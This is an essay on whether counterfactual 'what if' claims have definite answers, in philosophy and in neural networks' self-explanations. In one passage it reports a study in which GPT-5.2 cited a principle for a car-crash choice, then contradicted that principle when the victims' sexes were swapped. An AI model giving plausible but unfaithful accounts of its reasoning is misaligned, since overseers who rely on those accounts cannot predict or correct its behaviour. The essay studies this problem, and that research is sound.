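# Whether minimal-change counterfactuals are determinate for neural networks, and what this means for their self-explanations

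## What is a minimal-change counterfactual, and what would make it determinate?

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. It has the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case", where A is called the antecedent. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis both held that the truth of such a claim depends on what happens in the most similar situations where A holds. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought the idea to machine learning, proposing that people affected by automated decisions should receive explanations of this form. In its example, a loan applicant learns that the bank refused the loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. A large part of the appeal was that people could use such an explanation without understanding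 how the bank's software works.

A minimal-change counterfactual supposes either the smallest change that makes a given antecedent true or the smallest change that flips the outcome. In both cases, "smallest" means smallest by some stated measure of distance.

Language models can offer explanations of this kind for their own answers. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which a clinician tells a model about a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, and the model predicts a high risk of heart disease. The clinician asks what would have to be different for the prediction to be low risk, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at a pressure of 110. Whether that reply is correct depends on what the model would have done with an input it never received, and there may not always be a fact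 about that.

### How a model gets from an input to an answer

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose results depend on a large set of numbers called weights. Krishnamurthy (2026) describes this calculation mathematically in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of some 50,000 to 100,000. The network takes the sequence of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. The weights don't change after training, so the network is then a fixed function that returns the same scores whenever it is given the same tokens.

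A further formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

where τ is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator chooses. Suppose that only "high" and "low" are in the running for the 60-year-old, and that "high" scores one point more. At temperature 1 the probability of "high" is 73 per cent. At temperature 0.5 it rises to 88 per cent, and at temperature 2 it drops to 62. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again for the token after that. This random draw is the sampling noise in the model's answer. At temperature 0 there is no draw, and the system always takes the token with the highest score. A prompt then has one continuation, whereas above 0 it has a distribution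 over continuations, a difference that *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) treats as fundamental.

A network gets its weights from a training run. For each position in a large body of text, the training program checks what probability the network gave to the token that came next and adjusts the weights to raise it. A run normally starts from random weights and takes the text in a shuffled order. A single number, the seed, fixes these random choices, so the same recipe with a different seed gives different weights. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found the results largely stable, with some exceptions. This is reassuring about the models' general quality, but it doesn't settle whether a model trained with another seed would have given the same verdict on one particular patient.

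A counterfactual about a model can therefore suppose a change to the input, the random draw or the training. The clinician and the loan applicant both ask about a change to the input, with the weights held fixed. Holding them fixed is less safe in the applicant's case. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) points out that the advice to earn more is good only if the bank has not changed its classifier by the time the applicant returns.

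### The forward question and the reverse question

For their experiments, Mayne and colleagues defined patients by age (11 values), sex (two), blood pressure (eight) and cholesterol level (11). Each of the 1,936 possible combinations is a point in the space of inputs. The model answers "heart disease" at some points and "no heart disease" at others, and the decision boundary is the line between these two regions.

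One can ask two questions about such a space. The forward question is what the output would be for a given altered input, *x′*. In symbols, this output is *f*(*x′*), where *f* is the whole procedure from prompt to answer. For the 60-year-old, one finds it by changing 135 to 110 in the prompt, leaving everything else alone and running the model. Mayne and colleagues stress that this run needs a fresh conversation, because the original prediction can bias the new one if it is still in the context.

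The reverse question starts from the other answer and asks for the nearest input that produces it. Verma and colleagues state the definition from Wachter and colleagues as a constrained minimisation:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \, d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here *x* is the actual input, *y′* is the other answer and *d* is the distance measure, which gives a number for how different two inputs are. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solved a softer version. For a network that returned a numerical score, they minimised λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*), raising the weight λ until the input they found scored close enough to *y′*. Such a search can get stuck at a solution that is best only among its neighbours, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

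The reply "110" can pass the forward test and still be a bad answer to the reverse question. Suppose the model would also have predicted low risk at 128. The reply is still true, but a clinician who takes 110 for the threshold will be wrong by a wide margin. Other changes may also flip the prediction. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) describes a woman whose bank truthfully tells her that she would have received a loan on twice her income. It may be equally true that she would have received it on her actual income had she been a man. The paper also connects the formula with the philosophers' account. It treats every possible input as a "possible world" and distance between inputs as dissimilarity between worlds, and proves that, for suitable distance measures, the smallest change that flips the prediction corresponds to a true counterfactual in Lewis's logic.

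### Determinate, indeterminate, unstable, unknown

A counterfactual is determinate if it has one correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. The forward question about 110 comes close to an ideal case, because the calculation has one result given the exact wording of the prompt, the weights and a temperature of 0. In practice, hosted models often give varying answers even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers, the order of addition affects the rounding, and the order depends on how many users' requests the server is processing together (the batch size). The batch size is in effect a hidden part of the input, and once it is also specified, the question has a single answer again.

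An indeterminate counterfactual has no single correct answer, because the question leaves out something the answer depends on. "If his blood pressure had been lower" is indeterminate when the model's answer differs between 134 and 110, unless the speaker or the context supplies a figure. The reverse question is also indeterminate, though less obviously, until someone chooses a distance measure. Suppose the only two nearby inputs that flip the answer for the 60-year-old are the same man aged 50 and the same man with a pressure of 123. Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance, which divides each change by the range of that feature and averages over the features. With four features, ages from 30 to 80 and pressures from 110 to 180, ten years come to 0.05 and twelve points of pressure to about 0.043, so the change in pressure is nearer. The model's behaviour is the same if we measure in plain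 years and points, but the change in age is then nearer, because ten is less than twelve.

Wachter and colleagues found that the nearest counterfactual can depend on how distance is measured. They trained a very small network to predict law students' first-year grades. For one student, with a grade-point average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39, it predicted slightly above-average grades. They then looked for the smallest change that would make the prediction exactly average. Under ordinary squared distance, the nearest such student had a grade-point average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they scaled each feature by how much it varies across students, the nearest had 3.0 and 34. For another student, the unscaled measure gave an impossible grade-point average of −1.6. Scaling seems more sensible here, but it is still a choice, and Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers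 have long debated how to measure distance between possible worlds without reaching agreement. Even with a chosen measure, two inputs that flip the output can be equally near.

Some counterfactuals are determinate but unstable, meaning they have a definite answer that changes when the prompt is altered slightly. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma from a prompt can change a model's output. If the model predicts low risk at 128 with the comma and high risk without it, each exact prompt has a definite answer, but a clinician who retypes the question may not get the same one. Mayne and colleagues tested for this effect with 50 rewordings of a prompt that asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to guess people's incomes from their age and education. The predictions agreed except in a narrow band around the decision boundary. They ran the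 test at temperature 1, so part of the band may be due to sampling noise rather than sensitivity to wording. Either way, the finding matters most for the reverse question, because the smallest change that flips an answer is by definition just across the boundary.

A counterfactual can also be determinate but unknown. Mayne and colleagues could ask the model about all 1,936 patients and look up the nearest flip, but larger spaces do not allow this. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that, for multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks), deciding whether changing at most a given number of features can flip the answer is NP-complete. This means that a proposed flip is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The result concerns worst cases, and many particular networks may be easier. For ordinary text, the space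 of possible edits is vastly larger than any table of patients. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues had models edit film reviews and short pairs of sentences, and they explicitly do not claim that the edits they collected are the smallest possible.

These conditions are easy to confuse because, except in the plainly determinate case, the person asking doesn't get a dependable answer. More computation can help with an unknown counterfactual, but not with an indeterminate one, where somebody has to decide what the question means. For an unstable one, it is probably useful to know how far the answer holds as the wording and the numbers change.

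### Self-explanations, and why anyone wants counterfactuals from them

A self-explanation is a model's statement, in words, of why it gave an answer. The reply about 110 is one kind, a self-generated counterfactual, which is an altered input that, according to the model's reply, would have changed its answer. The counterfactual is valid if the altered input does change the answer when tested. According to Mayne and colleagues, models often produce counterfactuals that are valid or minimal, but seldom both.

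Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome. They also think it is a mistake to classify explanations as either faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation short enough to be useful simplifies. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is.

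Researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process and compare it with an explanation, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the validity of those tests as an open problem. Many of them are counterfactual. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires an explanation to mention an added factor if and only if adding it changes the decision. Kalyvas and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the share of self-generated counterfactuals that flip the model's answer, which is validity in the sense above. Validity seems the better word, since a model can flip its own answer by changing every feature to an extreme value, which reveals very little about why it answered as it did. If there is no fact about whether the answer would have changed, there is no fact about whether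 an explanation passes any of these tests. Mayne and colleagues accordingly call validity ill-defined for a model without a consistent decision boundary.

Wachter and colleagues list three things a person facing an automated decision may want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a different one. The clinician may want similar things. A threshold at 128 would suggest that the model weighs blood pressure in a medically sensible way, while a flip caused by an irrelevant detail would be a reason to disregard the prediction. Using the counterfactual to decide what to change needs more care, because it describes only the model. Lowering the man's blood pressure to 110 would change the model's prediction, but might not change his risk by as much as the prediction suggests. An unfaithful explanation is wrong even about the model, and Herrewijnen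 and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on it.

An overseer, someone who checks that a model behaves acceptably, needs counterfactuals for a different reason. Nobody can test every case, so the overseer has to infer from some cases what the model will do in others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on this need, holding that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In one of its examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that going straight would kill the women, it chose to swerve. An overseer who had relied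 on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

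## When does a claim about what would have happened have a definite truth value?

Most philosophers approach this question through an account of what makes any counterfactual true, and for about fifty years the usual account has been Stalnaker and Lewis's. Hájek (2025), in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, traces Stalnaker's version to Frank Ramsey's suggestion that you judge an "if" sentence by adding the "if" part to your beliefs, adjusting the others only as far as consistency demands, and seeing whether the rest of the sentence then holds. Stalnaker turned this recipe for belief into a condition for truth by replacing the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, a complete way that things could have been.

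Write *A* > *C* for "if *A* had been the case, *C* would have been the case", and call a world where *A* holds an *A*-world. Stalnaker uses a selection function, *f*, which takes the actual world *w* and an antecedent *A* and returns the one *A*-world closest to *w*. Then

$$A > C \text{ is true at } w \iff C \text{ is true at } f(w, A)$$

Lewis does without the single closest world. He only compares worlds, writing *x* <<sub>*w*</sub> *y* when *x* is closer to *w* than *y* is:

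$$A > C \text{ is true at } w \iff \text{some } (A \wedge C)\text{-world } x \text{ has } x <_w y \text{ for every } (A \wedge \neg C)\text{-world } y$$

In words, some world where *A* and *C* both hold is closer than any world where *A* holds without *C*. On both accounts, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is automatically true.

Neither account requires the consequent to hold in every *A*-world, because "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true even though the match would not have lit in a room without oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a longer series in the style Lewis made famous: if I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race; if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have lost; if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg and my rivals were snails, I would have won after all. Adding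 detail to the antecedent can make a true counterfactual false because it changes which relevant world is closest.

Which worlds count as closest to ours depends partly on context. W. V. Quine imagined Caesar in command during the Korean War. We can say Caesar would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we are discussing his ruthlessness or his weapons. Lewis first judged closeness by everyday overall similarity. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button there would presumably have been a war, yet a world where the button fails and life goes on resembles ours much more than a world at war does. Lewis replied by ranking the criteria. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then by avoiding small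 violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. The button's failure would need an extra small violation, so the world at war is closer.

### Ties and conditional excluded middle

Stalnaker's function returns exactly one world, so no two *A*-worlds can tie for closest. This is the uniqueness assumption. In his best-known objection, Lewis supposes that the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. *A*-worlds where both are Nigerian or Australian seem further off than they need to be, but according to *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?*, there is no good reason to think that the world where both are French is closer than the one where both are Italian, or the reverse.

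Uniqueness matters because of what follows from it when one also assumes that there is always at least one closest *A*-world (the limit assumption). For any possible *A* and any *C*:

1. By the limit assumption, there is at least one closest *A*-world.
2. By uniqueness, there is at most one. So there is exactly one; call it *v*.
3. Either *C* holds at *v* or it does not.
4. If *C* holds at *v*, then *A* > *C* is true. If it does not, ¬*C* holds at *v*, and *A* > ¬*C* is true.

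So one of the two counterfactuals is always true:

$$(A > C) \lor (A > \neg C)$$

This is conditional excluded middle. If it holds without qualification, then there is a fact about how each untossed coin would have landed.

Ordinary speech seems to favour the principle. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz report in *Illusions of Commutativity* that the principle has recently gained popularity because "it's not the case that if *A*, *C* would" appears to mean the same as "if *A*, *C* would not". Mandelkern (2019), in *Talking about worlds*, recalls that even Lewis, who rejected the principle, conceded that it sounds like a contradiction to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been.

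But conditional excluded middle conflicts with Lewis's account of "might". Lewis took "if *A*, *C* might have been the case" to mean that it is false that *C* would not have been the case if *A*, or ¬(*A* > ¬*C*). Given conditional excluded middle, ¬(*A* > ¬*C*) implies *A* > *C*. "If Matt had flipped the coin, it might have landed heads" would then imply that it would have landed heads, which is absurd. One of the two principles must therefore be rejected. Stalnaker rejected Lewis's reading of "might" and took the word to express the speaker's uncertainty about the whole conditional, so the sentence about the coin means that, for all we know, it would have landed heads if Matt had flipped it.

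Stalnaker treated closeness as vague in the way that colour words are vague. Many selection functions fit the way we use the words. If we suppose that Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, some select a world where both are French and others a world where both are Italian, and our usage gives no basis for choosing between them. Stalnaker therefore applied supervaluation, which counts a claim as true if it is true on every admissible selection function, false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise.

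| If they had been compatriots... | Selecting a French world | Selecting an Italian world | Stalnaker | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both would have been French | true | false | indeterminate | false |
| it would not have been that both were French | false | true | indeterminate | false |
| one or other of the two claims above | true | true | true | false |

Stalnaker thus keeps conditional excluded middle as a general truth, but in this case the disjunction is true and neither disjunct is. Lewis gives every claim in the table a definite truth value, but he has to call false something that sounds like a truism. Neither Stalnaker nor Lewis gives one correct answer to the question of which nationality the composers would have shared.

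### The line longer than an inch

Lewis also rejected the limit assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* gives his example of a line that is exactly one inch long. Among the worlds where the line is longer than an inch, one where it is 1.1 inches is closer to the actual world than one where it is 1.2 inches, and one where it is 1.01 inches is closer still. No world is closest, because for any excess there is a smaller one.

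Lewis designed his definition to work even when there is no closest world, and often it does. "If the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been shorter than two inches" is true under this definition, because a world with a 1.1-inch line is closer than any with a line of two inches or more. But the definition gives no answer to whether the longer line's length would have been a rational number of inches. For every world with a rational length there is a closer one with an irrational length, and vice versa, so both "it would" and "it would not" are false.

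Hájek thinks that the example does Lewis more harm than good. He uses his own height, but the same argument applies to the line. On Lewis's ordering, if the line had been longer than an inch, it would have exceeded an inch by less than a half, by less than a third, by less than a quarter, and so on. Lewis and Stalnaker both accept agglomeration, the rule that *A* > *C*<sub>1</sub> and *A* > *C*<sub>2</sub> together imply *A* > (*C*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *C*<sub>2</sub>). If the rule extends to infinitely many consequents, as Hájek thinks it should, then the line would have exceeded an inch by less than every fraction 1/*n*. No line longer than an inch does that, so if the line had been longer than an inch, it would not have been longer than an inch. Replacing "longer than" with "at least" doesn't help much. On the same ordering, if Hájek had been at least seven feet tall, he would have been exactly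 seven feet tall, to infinitely many decimal places.

Stalnaker defends the limit assumption on practical grounds. He argues that in most conversations tiny differences do not count, so lines whose lengths differ by less than some threshold, perhaps a millimetre, are equally close to the actual one. Where every difference does count, he thinks it is a mistake to use an antecedent as loose as "if the line were longer than an inch", just as it would be a mistake to ask for the shortest line longer than an inch. This seems right for most everyday purposes, but it makes the existence of a closest case depend partly on how finely we choose to measure, and a coarser measure makes ties for closest more likely.

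### Chance and unspecific antecedents

The problems so far arise from the ordering of worlds. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, a draft that has drawn many replies, Hájek raises two more that would affect almost every kind of ordinary counterfactual.

Chance may prevent a claim about what would have happened from being true. Hájek borrows two stories from Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and a thief takes it before they can look. Tweedledee is sure that it landed heads and Tweedledum that it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker says that neither is right unless some further fact settles the matter. Hájek goes further and says that both are wrong. On his view, if the toss is a matter of chance, nothing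 about the world determines how the coin would have landed, so "it would have landed heads" is false.

His main reason for calling "it would have landed heads" false rather than indeterminate is that the coin might have landed tails, since tails had a chance. "It might have landed tails" and "it would have landed heads" cannot both be true, so the truth of the first makes the second false. In the same way, if a car is blue all over, it is false, not indeterminate, that the car is green all over.

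Hájek argues that a very high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. Suppose it were enough, and imagine tossing a coin 100 million times with a 0.999999 chance of heads on each toss. Then the first toss would land heads, the second would land heads, and so on, so by agglomeration all of them would. But the chance of 100 million heads in a row is about 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>, so by the same standard they would not all land heads. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises with more tosses. The argument is a good one against anyone who accepts agglomeration, but it also threatens ordinary counterfactuals. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that if I jump I will not come down. If any chance of failure defeats "would", then "if I had jumped, I would have come down" is false, along with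 most of the counterfactuals that people assert.

The other problem is that antecedents leave out details. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, gives the example of telling his partner, who has just put a plate away, that if she had dropped it, it would have fallen to the floor. But she might have dropped it playfully with one hand to catch it with the other. The antecedent doesn't exclude this possibility, which doesn't depend on quantum physics.

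In a deterministic world, the laws and the exact state of things at one time fix everything that comes later, but "if you had tossed the coin" does not specify an exact state. As Dorothy Edgington pointed out in 2004, in a passage that Hájek quotes, a definite result follows only from supposing "how exactly down to the minutest detail you tossed it". The counterfactual covers many exact tosses, some landing heads and some tails, since a slightly harder flick might have given the other face. Determinism therefore does not guarantee a fact about how the coin would have landed.

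### Conditional chances in place of closest worlds

Hájek (2025) uses these worries to argue against closest-world accounts altogether. He thinks they go wrong by considering only the closest *A*-worlds, however closeness is defined. For example, he did not click his fingers at any time last year. On Lewis's priorities, the closest world where he did is the one that matches ours exactly for as long as possible, so if he had clicked them, he would have done it at the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve. The same goes for billions of other people who didn't click theirs, so if they had, they would all have done it at the same moment.

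Hájek's case of a tritium atom that did not decay last year is an even bigger problem for Lewis, because physics gives us the chances. The chance that the atom decays in a given second is highest at the start of the year and falls with each second after that. But Lewis's priorities imply that if it had decayed last year, it would have done so in the last second, the least probable one. Hájek thinks we should follow probability rather than distance.

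A similar problem affects antecedents that contain "or". "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" sounds false to nearly everyone Hájek has asked. But if Rome is easier to get to, we are in Rome in all the closest worlds, so the sentence is true on the minimal-change account.

He proposes instead that

$$A > C \text{ is true} \iff ch_t(C \mid A) = 1$$

Here *ch<sub>t</sub>*(*C* | *A*) is the chance of *C* given *A* at a time *t*, which he calls the fork time, shortly before the antecedent, when things could still have gone either way. The fork time should be early enough for the antecedent to come about smoothly (Nixon reaches for the button rather than suddenly lunging at it) but late enough to leave most of history unchanged. Every outcome with a positive chance counts, so the account doesn't have to choose between the composers both being French and both being Italian. It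 also allows graded claims. "If I had tossed this fair coin, it would have landed heads" is false, but "if I had tossed it, there would have been a 50 per cent chance of heads" is true.

This view implies that most everyday counterfactuals are false. Hájek accepts this, and explains our attachment to them by saying that they are approximately true, in the way that France is approximately a hexagon. When the chance that the cup would have fallen is very nearly 1, saying that it would have fallen is close enough to the truth. Hannes Leitgeb avoids the conclusion by requiring only a very high chance, but then agglomeration fails, because it can be true of each of two outcomes that it would have happened but false that both would have. If the threshold is 0.9, for example, two independent outcomes with a chance of 0.93 each meet it, but the chance of both is only about 0.86.

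The fork time is another difficulty. To evaluate what would have happened if cats could talk, we would need to know exactly when it became settled that they cannot, a question raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under determinism, the account also needs chances over the different ways I might have tossed the coin. Hájek is open to such chances. The graded claim can be no more definite than they are, so it seems to me to make unspecificity explicit, and sometimes measurable, rather than remove it.

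### Replies to the sceptic

Kocurek (2022), in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, accepts that chance creates a problem for counterfactuals but disputes that it makes them false. Before a toss, "the coin will land heads" is unsettled, but we don't normally call it false. Kocurek proposes treating "the coin would have landed heads" as unsettled too. He also finds a difficulty in the two principles behind Hájek's argument: that an outcome with some chance could have happened, and that "would" clashes with "could have failed to".

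The difficulty is a dilemma. Suppose that a coin can land heads while having some chance of not landing heads. If it did so, it would land heads, since that is part of the supposition. But it would also have a chance of not landing heads, so it could fail to, and these two conclusions contradict each other. Now suppose instead that landing heads rules out any chance of not landing heads. Then, if the coin could land heads, it could have no chance of tails. That clashes with its having some chance of tails, so we could never say that a coin would have some chance of heads and some chance of tails. Both results are absurd. Kocurek responds by distinguishing arguments that preserve truth from arguments that preserve settled truth, meaning truth with chance 1. On his account, Hájek's premises show only that most counterfactuals are not settled.

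Kocurek reports Hájek's reply to the comparison with the future, which is that a claim about tomorrow's toss is settled when the coin lands, while a claim about a coin that nobody tosses is never settled that way. Kocurek accepts this difference but doubts that it makes the counterfactual false. I think that is fair, though the difference does mean that we can't find out the answer by waiting.

Boylan (2024) argues in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* that anyone sceptical about counterfactuals must also be sceptical about the future. He asks us to imagine seeing a plate slip from someone's hand without seeing which hand it was.

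1. We know that the plate will smash.
2. So we know that either it did not fall from the left hand or it will smash.
3. It may have been the left hand, for all we know. So we know that if it fell from the left hand, it will smash.
4. But there is a tiny chance that it will not smash. If such a chance makes "would" conditionals false, it should do the same to this "will" conditional, and nobody can know what is false.

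To avoid the contradiction, the sceptic has to reject the first line, and so deny that we know most of what we think we know about the future. Boylan considers a sceptic who treats "will" and "would" differently, and gives two further arguments that connect them. He suggests that what counts as knowing varies with context, so we know the plate would smash as long as nobody has brought up quantum tunnelling.

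This is a serious objection to the claim that *most* counterfactuals are false, but a weaker one to the claim that there is no fact about how a fair coin would have landed. Nobody thinks they know how a fair coin will land, so the second claim doesn't threaten anything we ordinarily know.

Stefánsson defends such facts even for the fair coin. He posits primitive modal facts, or "counterfacts", which do not follow from anything that actually happens. In his formal model, a possibility is a pair of worlds: the actual one and the one that would have been actual if *A*. Two possibilities can therefore match in everything that happens but differ in what would have happened. Conditional excluded middle then holds. Either Bizet and Verdi would both have been French if they had been compatriots, or they would not, and one of these is a fact, although nobody could discover which. Stefánsson accepts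 that there is also a single fact about exactly how his partner would have dropped the plate.

Hájek replies that the counterfacts explain nothing and that there are far too many of them. They rest on no other facts, and there must be one for every antecedent. Since each could presumably have been different, there must also be facts about what it would have been in that case, and so on without end. He thinks this only deepens the mystery of how an untossed coin could have a result. Even if Stefánsson is right, the practical gain is small for evenly balanced cases. The question about the coin would have a correct answer, but Tweedledee would still have no reason to prefer heads.

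In a 2018 talk, *Chances and Conditionals*, Hugh Mellor held that chances do not make counterfactuals false, because a single event can have a chance even in a deterministic world, where hidden variables settle the outcome. He added that even under indeterminism a counterfactual can be reliable and, for some values of the chances, can be known to be reliable. The point about hidden variables shows that chance alone does not imply indeterminacy. But Edgington's point still applies, because hidden variables settle how the coin would have landed only if the antecedent, or something in the context, fixes what their values would have been.

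### Morgenbesser's coin

The cases so far concern a coin that nobody tossed. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser noticed that our judgments are different when someone did toss it. Suppose you decline a bet on heads, and the coin comes up heads. Most people agree that if you had bet on heads, you would have won.

On the accounts above, it is hard to see why they should. The toss came after your decision and was a matter of chance. On Lewis's priorities, a world where you bet and the coin lands heads resembles ours in one more particular fact than a world where it lands tails, but such resemblance is supposed to count for little or nothing. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. On Hájek's formula, if we put the fork time just before the bet, the chance of winning given the bet was one half, so the friend's remark is false. Before the toss, nobody would have been entitled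 to say "if you bet heads, you will win".

The intuition seems to come from the fact that your bet had no influence on the coin. We therefore have little reason to suppose that the toss would have gone differently, so we hold its result fixed. Structural causal models, which represent what depends on what, formalize this reasoning. The opposite intuition comes from thinking of the counterfactual as a rerun. If we went back to the moment of the bet, changed your decision and let things unfold again, the coin could land tails, just as it could have the first time.

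The answer can depend on details of the story. If the person tossing the coin would have waited a second for you to put your money down, the toss would have been slightly different, and it is much less clear that you would have won. The phrase "if you had bet heads" can be read as asking about this particular toss or about a toss in general, so people who agree on all the facts, including the chances, may still disagree about the case because they are answering different questions.

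### Four ways for determinacy to fail

A question about what would have happened can therefore lack a single correct answer for four reasons, each with a different remedy.

| What goes wrong | Example | What would give an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Several closest cases tie, and they disagree | Bizet and Verdi as compatriots | A finer measure of closeness, if there is a good reason for one |
| There is no closest case | The line longer than an inch | A smallest difference that counts |
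| The antecedent leaves out details that matter | Tossing a coin in a deterministic world | The missing details, or probabilities for them |
| The outcome is a matter of chance | An indeterministic toss that never took place | Nothing for the single outcome, unless there are counterfacts; the chance itself may be definite |

If a counterfactual lacks a definite truth value because its antecedent omits details, stating the antecedent more fully will always help in a deterministic world. It never helps with genuine chance, which remains after every detail is specified. Morgenbesser's coin involves both problems. The toss was chancy, but it actually happened, so the speaker can make the question definite by specifying that the coin lands as it actually did.

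A counterfactual can also have a unique closest case and still no good answer. Lewis's priorities select midnight on New Year's Eve as the moment of the finger-click, but nothing in the supposition that Hájek clicked his fingers some time last year favours that moment. The precision comes from the measure of closeness. A measure that always returns one nearest case will do so even when the question leaves the matter open, so anyone who proposes such a measure has to show that it suits the question.

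## Does a trained network have a definite answer for every small change to its input?

A trained network has a definite output for every small change to its input, provided that someone writes out the altered input in full. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe a network as a chain of functions. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and applies a simple fixed function, and its output is the next layer's input. Every step returns exactly one result for each input, so the whole chain does too. If the arithmetic is exact and the system always takes the highest-scoring token, the choice of token is also definite, as long as a fixed rule breaks any ties.

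A counterfactual that specifies an exact input therefore avoids the problems of the untossed coin. The calculation involves no chance, and the antecedent picks out a single case, so Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts agree about it. The network would return a prediction even for an input that makes no sense, such as a patient aged 400, though that prediction would be of little use.

The procedure must also include a way to get an answer from the output. For multiple-choice questions, some researchers take the letter the model writes, and others take the option whose text the model gives the highest probability. These methods can disagree, so "the model's answer" is ambiguous until the procedure specifies which one to use.

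### What "had the patient been older" leaves open

People who ask counterfactual questions rarely specify an exact input. Suppose the clinician asks whether the model would still have predicted a high risk of heart disease if the 60-year-old man had been older. "Older" could mean 61 or 85. Even if it means 70, the prompt could say "a 70-year-old man", "male, aged 70" or "born in 1956". These are different sequences of tokens, so the network's prediction may differ between them.

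The question also doesn't specify which other facts change with his age. Blood pressure tends to rise as people get older, so a typical man of 80 would not have this patient's readings. The clinician can change only the age, or change the age and adjust the other readings to match. The model may give different predictions for these two patients.

Wachter and colleagues' definition holds all the other variables constant. This is easy to compute and is the natural way to find out how the model responds to the age it is given, but the altered patient may not resemble any real person. Verma and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that a new degree would have secured the loan. She can't get the degree without also getting older, and the model may take age into account. Asher and colleagues treat features as independent to get a simple distance measure, and acknowledge that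 this assumption is false for typical learning algorithms. If the clinician wants to know what the model would predict for this man in 20 years' time, she also needs to estimate how his blood pressure will change.

Supervaluation suits such loose questions. "If he had been older, the prediction would still have been high risk" is indeterminate if the model predicts high risk for some admissible older versions of the patient, or under some admissible wordings, but not others. Unlike Tweedledum and Tweedledee, the clinician can investigate, because each version has a definite answer and she can run the model on as many as she likes. But she still has to decide which versions are admissible.

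### The nearest change for one loan applicant

As the law students' grades showed, the answer to the reverse question depends on the distance measure. A simple loan rule lets us work out exactly how. A bank approves a loan if

$$\frac{\text{income}}{10} + \frac{\text{savings}}{5} \geq 10$$

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 15 scores 5 + 3 = 8, so the bank refuses her. She would have reached 10 with 10 more in savings or with 20 more in income. A mixture would also do, as long as the extra income plus twice the extra savings comes to 20.

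Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, review the distance measures that researchers use for this purpose. The most common is the sum of the changes, known as L1 or Manhattan distance, which tends to alter few features. Others are the straight-line distance (L2), the largest single change (L∞) and the number of features that change (L0). Researchers may also divide each change by the feature's spread, a number for how much it typically varies from person to person. Applied to this applicant, the measures give different results:

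| Distance measure | Nearest change that gets the loan |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes, in thousands of dollars | Savings up by 10 |
| Sum, after dividing by spreads of 20 for income and 5 for savings | Income up by 20 |
| Sum, after dividing by spreads of 20 for income and 10 for savings | A tie between income alone, savings alone and every exact mixture |
| Straight-line distance, in thousands of dollars | Income up by 4 and savings up by 8 |
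| Largest single change, in thousands of dollars | Both up by about 6.7 |
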